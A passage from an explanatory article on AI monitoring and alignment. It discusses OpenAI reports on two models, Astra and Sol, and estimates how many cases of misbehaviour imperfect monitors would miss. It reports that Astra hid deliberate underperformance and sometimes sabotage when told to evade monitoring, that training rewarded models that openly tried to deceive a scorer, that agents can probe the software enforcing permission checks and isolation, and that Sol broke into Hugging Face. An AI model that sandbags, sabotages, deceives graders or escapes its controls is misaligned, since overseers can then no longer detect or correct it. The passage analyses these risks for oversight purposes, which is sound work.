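The opposing view is that developers must train better motives, because people can't stop actions they don't notice. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and could sometimes hide sabotage.

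These results come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, so they don't establish that it hides anything in ordinary use. But a modest decline in monitoring could cancel a large improvement in behaviour. If monitors produce $F$ correct flags and catch a share $d$ of misbehaviour, the number of cases they miss is

$$F \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

If all the flags in OpenAI's simulation were correct and the monitors caught 95% of Sol's misbehaviour, they would have missed about 4 cases. For Astra, which had 34 flags, they would have missed about 2 cases at the same detection rate, 4 at 90%, and 8 or 9 at 80%. At 80%, Astra would have misbehaved much less often than Sol overall but had more than twice as many undetected cases.

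Developers who train models to have better motives still need monitoring to check whether the training worked. OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning and discovered that its training had rewarded cheating. That review was possible because the agents in July wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. If a model revealed less in its reasoning, monitoring would be less reliable and faults in its training would be harder to find. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

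Permission checks and network isolation don't depend on the model's reasoning either, so they should hold up better as that reasoning becomes less informative. But a capable agent can look for flaws in the software that enforces them. Astra is considerably better at finding such flaws than Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.
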